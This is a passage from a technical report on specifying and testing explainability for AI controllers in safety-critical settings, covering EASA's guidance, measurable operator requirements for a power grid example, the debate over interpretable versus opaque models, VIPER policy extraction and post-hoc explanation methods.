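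The level of abstraction is the amount of detail in an explanation (EXP-13). Operators need a short explanation in an emergency and can absorb a longer one when their workload is low. Novices usually need more detail than experts. EASA also notes that people who trust a system may accept less explanation. Trust is a poor basis for setting the level of detail, however, because operators who trust the system too much need the details most. Where the system allows it, operators should be able to adjust the level themselves (EXP-14).

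Timeliness covers when the explanation arrives (EXP-15) and whether the operator can ask for more (EXP-16). In EASA's example, an AI system that can lower an aircraft's undercarriage should inform the crew beforehand, because the action changes how the aircraft performs. When time is very short, an explanation may be useful only afterwards. EASA also counts what operators learn in training as a "latent" form of explainability, because they later use it to interpret the system's behaviour.

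EASA covers validity in one sentence, which asks the applicant to ensure that the explanation for each relevant output is valid (EXP-17). It gives anticipated means of compliance for the other four attributes but none for validity. This gap is serious because the other four attributes do not establish fidelity. Until EASA fills it, an applicant has to propose its own test of validity.

Two more objectives concern the operator's response to the monitors. EXP-18 requires training and instructions to include procedures for responding when the system reports unfamiliar inputs or low confidence. EXP-19 requires warnings of unsafe operating conditions to arrive in time for the operator to act.

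None of these objectives contains a numerical threshold. This is reasonable for a document that covers cockpits, control towers and maintenance hangars, but each applicant therefore has to derive its own thresholds from the task.

A requirement should measure whether operators trust good advice and distrust bad advice, rather than rely on a trust score. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) includes trust and user acceptance among the purposes of explanation, and suppliers can easily measure both with a questionnaire. However, EASA observes that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not increase trust in the system. Such a warning may be the most valuable one an operator receives. McDermid and colleagues add that explanations presented as more rigorous or complete than they are contribute to unjustified trust.

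### How the need changes with the level of automation

EASA's Issue 02 divides each of its three main levels in two and states what the end user needs at each.

| Level | EASA's example | Explanation needed during operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Enhanced display of nearby traffic | Nothing beyond existing rules on display design |
| 1B | Assistant that proposes a diversion | Enough to support the user's decision |
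| 2A | Automatic configuration for the approach | Enough to cooperate with the system |
| 2B | Virtual co-pilot | Enough to negotiate and argue towards a shared goal |
| 3A | One person on the ground managing several drones | Enough to override a decision when necessary |
| 3B | Fully autonomous flight | None, because there is no end user |

The neural network for the overloaded line would be at Level 1B, because it only advises. At Level 3A, nobody watches the system continuously, so an explanation has to inform someone who was attending to something else a moment earlier. A requirement should therefore specify a performance test that begins while the person is occupied with another task.

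The entry for Level 3B follows from EASA's definition of operational explainability, whose purpose is to help an end user act. Level 3B has no end user, so there is no operational explainability to specify. Engineers, certifiers and investigators still need explanations, which EASA expects at every level. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, an article on an earlier concept paper, EASA's Guillaume Soudain calls full oversight of the design phase a mandatory prerequisite at all levels and says Level 3B will also require "extremely powerful safety and security analyses".

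But a system without an end user can still affect people who have to react to it. An air traffic controller who directs other aircraft around an autonomous one needs to know what the autonomous aircraft is about to do. An operator in a neighbouring control room needs the same warning when a fully automatic system reroutes power across the boundary. EXP-01 can include these people because it covers people other than end users at any stage of the system's life. An applicant at Level 3B should list them there and specify what they need in real time.

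EASA's Proposed Issue 03 keeps the two kinds of explainability and adds two kinds of oversight for Level 3, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial summary of the proposal's opening chapters. In remote oversight, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In delegated oversight, an independent technical system replaces the human monitor. If the final version keeps delegated oversight, some information that now goes to an operator will go to another machine. A requirement for that information would specify a signal and a response time, and people wouldn't need to understand it.

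### Grading a system instead

A buyer can also require one of the graded levels in IEEE 7001-2021, a transparency standard that Leue and colleagues cite, instead of leaving "transparent" undefined in the contract. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (2026) proposes a similar scale for systems that change their own behaviour while running. Its six levels run from 0, for no focus on explainability, to 5, for full self-explainability. Level 3 adds the ability to tailor explanations to different groups of people.

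None of the working approaches in that review exceeds Level 2. One of them, MAB-EX, reaches Level 4 as a concept, but its implementation is far below that. EASA allows the amount of detail to be set by the designer as a default, by the user, or by a system that adapts to the context. The review's findings are a reason to be wary of the adaptive option, so the grid company would do better to order one fixed display for its operators and a separate set of tools for engineers.

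A buyer can also learn from a grade which explanation functions a system has, but not whether they improve anyone's decisions. The grid company might use grades to compare suppliers, but it would still need to test a product with its own operators before accepting it.

### Asking the people who will use it

Designers often guess what operators want to know. In *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022) argue that developers should involve representative samples of all stakeholders when designing explanations, instead of building the system and then testing it on users.

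*Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?* (Taylor, Jay and colleagues, 2022) is an interview study from the nuclear industry. According to Luckcuck and colleagues, the researchers presented 16 stakeholders with scenarios, asked what information they would want and compared the answers with how people explain things. This method can reveal needs that designers have missed. But people answering calmly may ask for more information than they could use during an alarm, so their answers are better treated as candidate requirements. They may also say what they think they ought to say. Luckcuck and colleagues mention another approach, in which researchers use short stories about ethical requirements to avoid this problem.

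They also separate two kinds of question. An operator may ask why a robot took one route instead of another, while an inspector may ask why it can't do something, to check that it will obey a safety rule. In their example, an inspector asks a rover in a nuclear waste store why it can't go to a certain point. The rover's software tries the instruction without moving the rover, and reports that the point is too close to a storage drum.

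The inspector's question makes a good requirement because the correct answer is known in advance. A tester can list forbidden actions and check that the system refuses each for the right reason. The rover can report its reasons because its high-level decisions come from written plans and logical rules. A neural network that recommends switching actions has no such rules to report, so the grid company would have to use a separate rule-based check to answer the question.

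In the more recent *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), air traffic controllers thought aloud while watching two software agents, Hawk and Falcon, manage a simulated sector. The display marked the aircraft that an agent had identified as relevant to its decision. In one case, Hawk identified a risk that a faster aircraft would catch up with a slower one. One controller disagreed, saying "the catch up speed is 12 knots, which is basically nothing". The controllers were able to diagnose Hawk as overcautious just by seeing which aircraft it had picked out.

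In Sheh and Monteath's terms, the display identified the inputs without showing how the agent used them, and the air traffic controllers inferred the rest from experience. This suggests that the grid company could highlight the lines and meters behind each recommendation. The sessions were meant to improve the design, so they do not establish how often air traffic controllers would catch a mistake during a busy shift. Establishing that rate takes a numerical requirement.

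### Four requirements for the overloaded line

The figures in these requirements are invented, like the rest of the example. The tests with operators use a simulator and cases the operators have not seen before.

**Time to understand.** Within 30 seconds of a recommendation appearing, at least 90 per cent of trained operators must correctly state which line is overloaded, which breakers would move and what flow is predicted on the line. A vaguer requirement, such as "explanations shall be easy to understand", could be met with a survey in which operators call the screen clear, even if many of them misread it.

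The requirement also needs a sample size. If 29 operators each take the test once and all pass, the grid company can be 95 per cent confident that the true pass rate is at least 90 per cent. If the rate were exactly 90 per cent, all 29 would pass only 4.7 per cent of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). To allow one failure, the company needs 46 operators. Testing ten people several times each gives weaker evidence, because one person's results tend to be similar.

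The confidence percentage on the screen must be the probability that the recommended action will relieve the overload without causing another. The supplier groups test cases by displayed percentage into ten-point bands, with at least 1,000 cases in each. In every band, the actual success rate must be within five percentage points of the average displayed percentage. At least 80 per cent of the recommendations that fail must have had a displayed percentage below 70.

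A network that displays 99 per cent for everything would satisfy the vague version, "the system shall display its confidence", but the comparison within bands rules it out. That comparison would still pass a network that displays 92 per cent every time if 92 per cent of all its recommendations succeed, even though the display wouldn't help the operator tell good advice from bad. The condition on failures rules this out too. Each band needs many cases because, with only 200 and a success rate near one half, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so an accurate display could easily fail by chance. With 1,000 cases, it is about 1.6 points.

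**Detection of wrong advice.** Operators must reject at least 90 per cent of wrong recommendations within seven minutes, and accept at least 90 per cent of sound ones. One recommendation in 20 is wrong. A quarter of the wrong ones result from a faulty meter that also causes errors in the load-flow calculation.

The requirement "explanations shall help operators to detect errors" is vague. An operator who rejects every recommendation would catch every error, so the testable version also counts how often operators accept sound advice. Operators might also catch errors using the load-flow calculation alone, without any help from the explanation. The faulty-meter cases address this, and the company should repeat them with the explanation hidden to see whether detection gets worse. Testing at a realistic error rate is slow, because if one recommendation in 20 is wrong, collecting 29 wrong ones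 takes 580 recommendations. Testers could save time by making half the advice wrong, but operators would then be far more suspicious than they are in a real control room.

**Finding a fault.** The grid company's tester takes ten copies of the network and plants a different fault in each, for example by swapping the readings from two substations in the training data before retraining. The supplier's engineers, who do not know what the faults are, must identify at least eight of the ten. They have five working days for each copy.

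A supplier could meet the vague version of this requirement, "Engineers shall be able to investigate the network's decisions", by handing over every parameter. The planted faults test whether the engineers' tools are more useful than a list of parameters. Ten copies is still a small sample, so a team that on average finds only half of such faults would pass about one time in 18.

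## Choosing between an interpretable and an opaque controller

The four requirements for the overloaded line set out what operators and engineers must be able to do, but neither they nor Articles 13 and 14 of the AI Act specify what kind of model the supplier must build. The grid company could buy a neural network or ask for a decision tree small enough to print on one page. The supplier's engineers would find planted faults far more easily in the tree, because they could read it. The tree would still be a bad purchase if it left more lines overloaded. The company therefore needs to know how much performance it would lose by choosing a readable model, and researchers disagree about how large that loss usually is.

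### The argument for interpretable models

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models. Rudin objects to post-hoc explanations because they can't have perfect fidelity. An explanation that matched the opaque model everywhere could replace it.

Rudin also argues that choosing an opaque model often gains nothing on structured data, meaning tables of meaningful measurements such as ages, voltages or line loadings. Once analysts have prepared such data properly, she finds little difference in accuracy between deep neural networks and much simpler methods, such as logistic regression or a short list of rules. She points out that a chart from the US defence research agency DARPA, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as interpretability rises, has no data behind it and no units on its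 axes.

One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, but a list of three if-then rules based on age, sex and past offences has similar error rates on data from one Florida county. However, COMPAS is not a machine learning model, and she writes that people could probably follow it if its owner published it. The comparison shows that a secret tool can be needlessly complicated, but it is weak evidence about neural networks.

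Rudin's team had to predict electrical failures on New York City's power grid from messy records, including trouble tickets typed by dispatchers and cable data from the nineteenth century. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. Rudin (2025) recalls in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that power engineers could read the team's logistic regression models, and their comments helped the team to correct the dataset and refine the problem. Interpretability increased accuracy in this case, because these corrections improved the predictions more than any change of algorithm had.

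A controller that reads more inputs is more likely to receive a wrong reading. If a neural network reads 130 meters and each is independently wrong 1 per cent of the time, at least one reading is wrong about 73 per cent of the time (1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73). For a decision tree that reads five meters, the chance is about 5 per cent. However, a network with many overlapping readings may be able to compensate for a bad one.

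### Why many good models make a simple one likely

Rudin explains these results with the "Rashomon effect", the statistician Leo Breiman's 2001 term for the existence of many different models that fit the same data about equally well. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss on the training data is below a chosen threshold.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) sets out conditions under which a large Rashomon set must contain a simple model. Suppose a high-degree polynomial fits the data well. If the Rashomon set is large, many nearby curves fit nearly as well. If this neighbourhood is wide enough, it includes polynomials of lower degree, and the analyst can use one of these with almost no loss of accuracy. The argument fails if the simple functions are too crude to approximate the complicated ones.

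Noise makes a large Rashomon set more likely. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) attributes this to how analysts respond to noise. When outcomes are partly random, complicated models fit random patterns in the training data and do badly on new data. Analysts notice this and restrict the search to simpler models, a larger share of which perform about as well as the best among them.

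Rudin's 2025 article acknowledges that the effect may be weaker when outcomes aren't noisy. For example, a photograph of a chair always contains a chair, and neural networks dominate image recognition. Controlling a power grid can involve both kinds of problem. Predicting whether a cable will fail next month is a noisy problem, but accurate meter readings almost fully determine whether a switching action will bring the line below 400 MW, because physics fixes the flow. The noise argument is therefore much stronger for a simple failure forecast than for a simple switching policy. A simple switching policy might still exist for another reason, such as a few well-chosen physical quantities capturing most of what matters.

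In *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025) looked for the effect in policies. They define it more strictly, as several policies that visit the same states and choose the same actions but differ internally, for example in which inputs influence them. In a partly random environment, a single run may succeed or fail by luck, so comparing two runs is not enough to show that two policies behave identically. They found such sets of policies. This supports Rudin only indirectly, since two networks can behave identically and both be unreadable. It also complicates explanation, because an accurate account of which meters influenced one network may be false of another that chooses the same actions.

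### The argument for proven performance

In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London defended opaque tools in medicine by arguing that doctors already use treatments nobody can explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. Plausible explanations have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of how breast cancer recurs seemed to support it, until clinical trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that tested accuracy matters more than anyone's ability to follow the model, and that regulators should limit each tool to the tasks it has passed tests on. Patients are harmed if doctors choose a simpler model that misses more cases.

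His argument depends on how little medicine knows about causes. He contrasts medicine with structural engineering, where engineers can calculate whether a bridge will carry its load. Power grids and aircraft resemble the bridge, so his reason for tolerating opacity is weaker for them than for a learned ventilator controller. But knowing the physics of a grid isn't enough to produce a good policy, because the grid company can calculate the effect of any one switching action and still have no time to try every combination of breakers. A neural network may find a good combination quickly, and the operator can use the same physics to check it. Known physics therefore makes it easier to prove that a controller performs well, as well as to demand reasons for what it does.

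London discusses a neural network that predicted deaths from pneumonia more accurately than the alternatives, but ranked people with asthma as being at low risk. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, which lowered their death rate. London argues that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that doctors should use the network only to predict outcomes under that care.

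The same thing could happen on a grid. Suppose records show that overloads on one line almost never lead to a disconnection, because operators always relieve them quickly. A model trained on those records may treat such overloads as harmless. London's remedy works for a forecast that operators read while following their normal procedures, but not for a controller that replaces the operators whose response made the overloads harmless. An engineer who read the rule in a decision tree could spot the mistake, whereas a simulator test would reveal it only if the simulated operators stopped responding.

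Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that some proposals for explainable AI apply a double standard, demanding more transparency from algorithms than is necessary or helpful. They review evidence that much human decision-making is also opaque. People justify an action by giving reasons, typically a belief and a goal, and are not expected to describe the activity of their neurons. Zerilli and his co-authors want explanations of algorithmic decisions to take the same form. They support a right to explanation, but doubt that an account of a system's inner workings is the most useful kind.

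Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the double standard argument into two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if so, demanding more transparent AI is mistaken. Hill rejects the argument. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard.

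In control systems, the second premise is the weaker one. The comparison with people suits an advisory system, because operators can check its suggestions as they would a colleague's. But a controller that acts directly often replaces an older program, such as an autopilot whose rules engineers can read, so human opacity is the wrong standard. A network's mistakes can also affect more sites than a tired operator's, because a supplier may install the same network in 50 control rooms, where it will respond in the same wrong way to the same readings. That is a good reason to demand more evidence about the network than about one operator, although the evidence could come from testing as well as from reading the model.

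### Sensor readings and camera images

Rudin and London disagree less than they seem to about a controller that reads a few sensors. Its inputs are structured and engineers know what each one means, so Rudin's argument for interpretable models applies. London defends opaque models where they perform better, and has no reason to prefer one that performs the same as a readable decision tree. The choice therefore depends on whether an opaque model performs better on the particular plant.

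A 640 by 480 camera image has 307,200 pixels, and a rule about the brightness of one pixel means nothing to a person. Rudin agrees that a short list of pixels is not a useful explanation. She describes neural networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of stored training images and classify it by adding up weighted similarities. For a photograph of a sparrow, such a network can show that it matched the head and throat with those of known sparrows. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they are based on. However, the measure of similarity is itself learned, so a person can see which parts the network matched but not why it treated them as similar. Recognising birds in still photographs is also much easier than steering a car.

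Engineers can also combine an opaque model with an interpretable one. In a car, an opaque network could estimate the distance to a pedestrian and the closing speed, and a small decision tree could use those two numbers to decide when to brake. Engineers would read and correct the tree, and would test the network against measured distances. The system as a whole would still not be interpretable, and if the network missed the pedestrian, the car might not brake even though the tree's rule was sound.

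### How VIPER turns a neural policy into a decision tree

A readable policy can be hard to train directly by reinforcement learning. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, tried an existing method on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a moving cart must keep a pole upright. After 200,000 practice runs, its tree scored 104.3 out of 200. Their own algorithm, VIPER, first trains a neural network and then uses it to teach a tree. It works in rounds:

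1. In the first round, the neural policy controls the plant, usually in a simulator. In later rounds, the latest tree does. VIPER records the states that the plant passes through.
2. VIPER labels each recorded state with the action that the neural policy would take there.
3. It adds the labelled states to those from earlier rounds.
4. It draws a new training set from this collection, choosing states more often when a mistake in them would be costly.
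5. It fits a decision tree to the new training set with CART, a standard algorithm published in 1984.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that performed best. For the video game Pong, Bastani and his co-authors used 80 rounds of ten runs each. *MAVIPER* (2022) extended the method to several learned agents acting together.

The tree has to control the plant during training because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never reach. In pole balancing, for example, a slightly inaccurate tree lets the pole lean further than the network would. If all the training examples came from the network's own runs, none would show how to recover from that lean.

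The costs in the fourth step come from two functions. Q(*s*, *a*) is the total reward expected from taking action *a* in state *s* and following the neural policy afterwards. V(*s*) is the total reward expected from following the neural policy from the start. The weight of a state is

w(*s*) = V(*s*) − min Q(*s*, *a*),

where the minimum is over all the available actions. The weight is therefore the reward lost by taking the worst possible action in that state once.

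In an invented grid example, a line carries 430 MW in state A. Rerouting power has a Q value of 100 and waiting has 20. The network reroutes, so V is 100 and the weight is 100 − 20 = 80. In state B, the line carries 300 MW. Waiting has a Q value of 100 and rerouting has 98, because unnecessary switching causes a little wear. The network waits, so the weight is 100 − 98 = 2. If the collection holds one record of each state, VIPER draws state A about 98 per cent of the time (80/82).

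Overloads are rare, so suppose the collection holds five records of state A and 95 of state B. Suppose also that the tree is so small that it must take the same action in every state. Without weights, it would learn to wait, which matches the network on 95 of the 100 records but loses 5 × 80 = 400 units of reward. With weights, state A counts for 400 and state B for 95 × 2 = 190, so the tree learns to reroute. It then matches the network on only five records but loses 190 units.

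The weight works less well when a disastrous action is always available. Suppose the operator can also open every breaker, with a Q value of 0 in both states. Both weights become 100, so the method no longer gives overloads extra weight. Engineers should therefore remove actions that the plant's rules forbid before they extract the tree.

Bastani and colleagues use a simple example to show why agreement with the expert network is a poor measure of a policy. A corridor has a large reward down a side turning near its left end. One policy copies the expert at every step except the turning, so it misses the reward and earns nothing. Another walks in the opposite direction, disagrees with the expert at almost every step, and collects an almost equally large reward. They also prove a performance guarantee for a related algorithm that uses the same weights as VIPER, but it doesn't formally cover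 VIPER because the proof needs a kind of loss function that decision trees lack.

### What VIPER achieved

The table gives the 2018 results, where higher scores are better. Each node in a tree is either a question about one input or a final action.

| Task | Nodes | Questions | Tree's score | Neural network's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole, moving the cart to the right | 3 | 1 | 200 | 200 |
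| Simplified Pong | 31 | 15 | 250 | 250 |
| Atari Pong | 769 | 384 | 21 | 21 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,878 | 4,014 | 4,189 |

The first three trees lost no performance, and the fourth lost about 4 per cent. The trees differ far more in size than in performance. The cart-pole tree is easy to read because it has one question and two possible actions, but a tree with 4,878 questions is too large for anyone to hold in mind. In Atari Pong, accepting a score of 20 instead of 21 reduced the tree from 769 nodes to 127. The weights also reduced the tree's size, as DAGGER, an earlier imitation method without them, needed 7,967 nodes to score 21.

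Engineers can correct a fault in a readable policy directly. The simplified Pong tree scored perfectly in testing, but an automated proof tool found that the paddle could oscillate and miss when the ball started near the edge of the screen. The researchers found the region where the tree's decisions were poor and corrected them by adding one node at the top. The tool then proved that the new tree never loses. A neural network would have needed retraining, which could have changed its behavior elsewhere.

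These trees could be smaller. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. One likely cause is that CART chooses one question at a time and never optimises the tree as a whole. Rudin says newer algorithms can find accurate small trees within minutes, even for large datasets. They minimise the error rate plus a penalty, λ, for each final branch of the tree. With λ = 0.01, an extra final branch is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

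### Newer work on formulas, forecasts and policies

Research from 2025 and 2026 extends the choice beyond trees to symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data. One version combines simple operations into candidate formulas and repeatedly improves them. Another starts with a library of possible terms and keeps only the few needed to fit the data. For a pendulum, the library might include the angle, its square and its sine, and the method should keep only the sine to explain the acceleration. A symbolic policy for cart-pole could be as short as "force = *a* × angle + *b* × angular speed", with two numbers to fit.

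Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo (2026), in *Explainable AI*, recommend such formulas for scientific discovery and note that some versions include control inputs. They also write that opaque models outperform interpretable substitutes, which conflicts with Rudin's view, probably because they consider different problems. Their examples include turbulent flow, where the data have very many dimensions and engineers don't know in advance which quantities matter, while Rudin works mainly with noisy tabular data. In science, Vinuesa et al. would accept some loss of accuracy for a simple general law, such as Kepler's ellipses. A plant owner has less freedom to do so, because each percentage point of lost accuracy may mean an overload that nobody relieves.

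Scaramuzza and Tamburri (2026), in *Tiny Machine-Learning Operations within Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested an interpretable model on a remotely operated machine that buries power cables under the sea. If the cable pushes back too hard, the guide that presses it into the trench retracts, and the crew may need an expensive second pass. The model warns of harmful load peaks up to three minutes ahead. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.84, which means that it gave a randomly chosen peak a higher risk score than a randomly chosen normal moment 84 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The model fits into 32 kilobytes on a small processor.

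Much of that performance came from expert knowledge. The researchers turned seven expert beliefs about what causes peaks, such as steering movements or higher speed, into model inputs. They included time delays because the guide reaches a given spot about 3.6 minutes after the front tools. Adding this knowledge halved the false alarms. The researchers could also check each belief by seeing whether its coefficient kept the same sign across cables. When they replayed the model's recommendations against past records, they estimated an 11 per cent reduction in non-productive time. A replay can't show how crews would have responded, and the model only makes forecasts, so the result is better evidence for using interpretable models to advise crews than for using them as controllers. The score of 0.84 doesn't indicate how well a neural network would have done on the same cables.

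Gross and colleagues report that ensembles of policies that behave identically were more robust to changed conditions than individual policies. They also report that combining such policies into "permissive" policies, which allow more than one action in a state, reduced the computation needed for verification while keeping optimal performance. An engineer who can't get a readable policy might still get one that is easier to verify.

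### Where readable policies fail

Controllers chosen for interpretability most often fall short because they are too large to understand. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a person can always list the conditions that led a deep VIPER tree to an action, but can't work through the whole tree. In their comparison with DAGGER, Bastani and his co-authors limited trees to between 4 and 16 levels, so even the 769-node tree applies at most 16 conditions to reach an action. An operator with several minutes could read those. But a regulator's assessor needs to know where the policy behaves badly across the whole operating domain, and the tree's 384 conditions are too many to work through for that purpose.

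Decision trees often grow large because each question compares one input with one fixed number. Suppose a power line's safe limit falls as the air gets warmer. On a graph of flow against temperature, the boundary between safe and unsafe slopes, and a tree can only approximate it with a staircase of thresholds. If an engineer supplies "flow divided by the limit at the present temperature" as an input, one question is enough. Good inputs can therefore shrink a tree more than a better algorithm can, but someone has to know the plant well enough to design them.

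Program-like policies have a similar dependence. According to the same 2024 paper, some methods learn them without a neural teacher, but people must first design the basic operations carefully. In 2018, Bastani and his co-authors noted that neural networks outperformed one such approach even on cart-pole. VIPER's weight is also easiest to compute for a short list of actions, which suits breakers better than valves that can open to any degree. Trees can handle continuous actions, but their size varies greatly with the task. For cart-pole, Bastani and his co-authors extracted a three-node tree that achieved a perfect score, using a linear formula instead of a fixed action at the end of each branch. That tree imitated a conventional controller rather than a neural network. The half-cheetah tree, which imitated a neural network, needed 9,757 nodes.

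The Atari Pong result also depended on the form of the inputs. The neural network played from images, whereas the tree received seven numbers describing the ball and the paddle. Bastani and his co-authors consider this reasonable for safety-critical systems, since most proofs need such a description anyway. But a system with a real camera has to compute those numbers from images, usually with another neural network.

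That network may also learn its own quantities. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input to a few numbers and then reconstructs the input from them. Vinuesa and colleagues use a video of a swinging pendulum to show how these numbers can correspond to the pendulum's angle and its rate of change, in which case engineers can write readable rules about them. But the numbers may just as easily be mixtures that have no physical name. A tree with the rule "brake if feature 3 exceeds 0.7" is small and easy to follow, but nobody knows what feature 3 represents. Before engineers call such a tree interpretable, they should show that each feature tracks a quantity they can measure independently.

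### Measuring the gap before accepting an opaque model

The relevant measurement is the difference in performance between the opaque model and the best readable one when each controls the same plant under the same conditions. Published results vary too much to replace this measurement. In VIPER's tests alone, the performance loss ranged from nothing to 4 per cent, and the decision trees had between 3 and 9,757 nodes.

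The grid company should first decide what counts as readable and how large a performance advantage would justify an opaque model. It could test readability by asking engineers to work out the policy's action by hand for 20 unfamiliar grid states within an hour. It should set the required advantage before paying for a neural network, because afterwards any small advantage will seem sufficient.

Next, the supplier trains several kinds of model on the same data. *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that if methods as different as neural networks, boosted trees and logistic regression perform similarly, the Rashomon set is probably large and a simple model may match them. If the neural network performs much better than the others, a simple model is less likely to match it, but better inputs could still close the gap.

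The readable model must then be built well enough for a fair comparison. Rudin questions whether anyone can reasonably judge interpretable models by comparing a 1984 tree algorithm with a modern neural network. She also admits that good interpretable models take more computation and expertise to build. A supplier that wants to sell a neural network has little incentive to do this, so a separate team should build the readable model, with help from people who know the plant. The team should try trees of several sizes and plot performance against size, since giving up a little performance may make a tree much easier to read, as it did in Pong. Rudin has proposed a law requiring organisations that introduce opaque models to report the accuracy of interpretable methods. The grid company can put the same condition in its tender without waiting for such a law.

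Both models must then control the simulated grid, because the corridor example showed that agreement on recorded states isn't enough. Each test case should give both models the same starting state, disturbances and sensor faults, and the tests should include the rare cases in which a mistake does the most harm.

Suppose that the company tests the neural network and a 31-node tree on the same 2,000 simulated overloads. Both relieve the overload in 1,930 cases, only the network does in 30, only the tree does in 10, and neither does in 30. The network succeeds in 98 per cent of cases and the tree in 97, a gap of one percentage point. Because the cases are the same, the gap depends only on the 40 in which exactly one model succeeded. Its standard error is about 0.3 points, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.6 points. The network is probably better, but if the company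 had decided that only a gap above two points would justify an opaque model, it should choose the tree.

Engineers should still examine the 30 cases in which only the network succeeded. If they all involve the same substation, adding one input might fix the tree. If the tree's failure would have blacked out a hospital in several of them, the average understates the harm of choosing the tree, and the company should have set a separate limit for such cases.

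If the gap exceeds the limit after a fair attempt, London's argument applies and the company has a reason to use the opaque model for the task it was tested on. If the gap is within the limit, the company would be accepting opacity for a benefit it has already judged too small. The company should repeat the comparison whenever the supplier retrains the network or adds sensors, because either change could widen or remove the gap.

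## Explaining an opaque model after the fact and checking the explanation

If the neural network beats the best readable tree by more than the grid company's limit and the company buys it, operators, engineers and investigators will need post-hoc explanations of its outputs. EASA leaves applicants to work out how to show that such explanations are valid. This is hard partly because different methods explain different things. With only a score for each meter reading, an operator can't tell which readings would have to change to alter the output.

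### Dividing an output among the inputs

Feature attribution gives each input a score for its part in an output. SHAP, a widely used attribution method, bases its scores on the Shapley value from game theory. Imagine switching the inputs one at a time from a baseline value to their actual value. Each input receives credit for the change in output when it switches. The credit depends on the order, so the Shapley value averages it over all possible orders:

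φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out input *i*. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in *S* have their actual values and the others have baseline values. The scores always add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

A hypothetical controller shuts down a chemical reactor when pressure or temperature is high. Its trip signal is 1 for a shutdown and 0 otherwise. Both readings are normal at the baseline, but now both are high. If we switch the readings from normal to high one at a time, the first one switched raises the signal from 0 to 1 and gets all the credit. Averaged over both orders, each reading gets 0.5.

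Lowering the pressure alone would not change the signal, because the high temperature is enough to keep it at 1, but an operator who sees these scores might expect a lower pressure to help. A second controller trips only when both readings are high. Its scores are also 0.5 each, because whichever reading switches second gets all the credit, yet lowering either reading would clear this trip.

The scores also depend on the baseline. If an engineer picks a baseline in which the temperature is already high, the first controller's signal starts at 1 and both scores are zero.

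LIME, another common method, makes many altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a simple formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original. If the four combinations of high and normal readings get equal weight, the best fit for the first controller is 0.25 + 0.5*p* + 0.5*t*, where *p* and *t* are 1 for a high reading and 0 for a normal one. The best fit for the second is −0.25 + 0.5*p* + 0.5*t*. The formulas differ only in the constant, which a bar chart of the coefficients of *p* and *t* leaves out.

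### Saliency maps

A saliency map displays an attribution for an image as a picture in which the brightest pixels have the highest scores. If a car brakes for a pedestrian, engineers hope the pedestrian's pixels are among the brightest. The simplest maps use the gradient, which measures how much a very small change in each pixel would change the output.

When an output is saturated, gradients fail to show which inputs caused it. If pressure and temperature are both far above their limits, a tiny change in either has no effect on the trip signal, so both gradients are zero even though the readings caused the trip. Integrated Gradients avoids this by adding up gradients along a path from a baseline, such as an all-black image for an image model, to the real input.

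A saliency map shows only where the important pixels are. If it highlights a pedestrian's legs, the network may recognise people, or it may brake for any pair of dark vertical stripes.

### Finding what would have to change

A counterfactual is an altered input, as close as possible to the original, for which the model gives a different output. For the first reactor controller, the counterfactual is an input with both pressure and temperature normal, while for the second it is enough for either one to be normal. Counterfactuals therefore show the operator which changes would be enough to avoid a trip, which the attribution scores did not.

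Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare*, produced counterfactuals for a neural network that predicts when a patient can come off a ventilator. The network gave one 78-year-old woman a score of 0.93, and any score above 0.5 means ventilation should continue. Three counterfactuals lowered her score to 0.44, 0.17 and 0.36. All three halved one pressure setting, changed the ventilator mode and added a successful breathing trial. The method did not alter features that nobody can change, such as her age.

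A counterfactual describes how the model's output would change if its inputs were different. Whether someone can make those changes in the patient, and whether the patient would then be ready to come off the ventilator, are medical questions. For example, a clinician can change the ventilator mode, but a successful breathing trial is a test result, and changing it in the record would not improve the patient's breathing. Jia and colleagues therefore suggest using counterfactuals to draw clinicians' attention to relevant information. They had not tried the network in operation.

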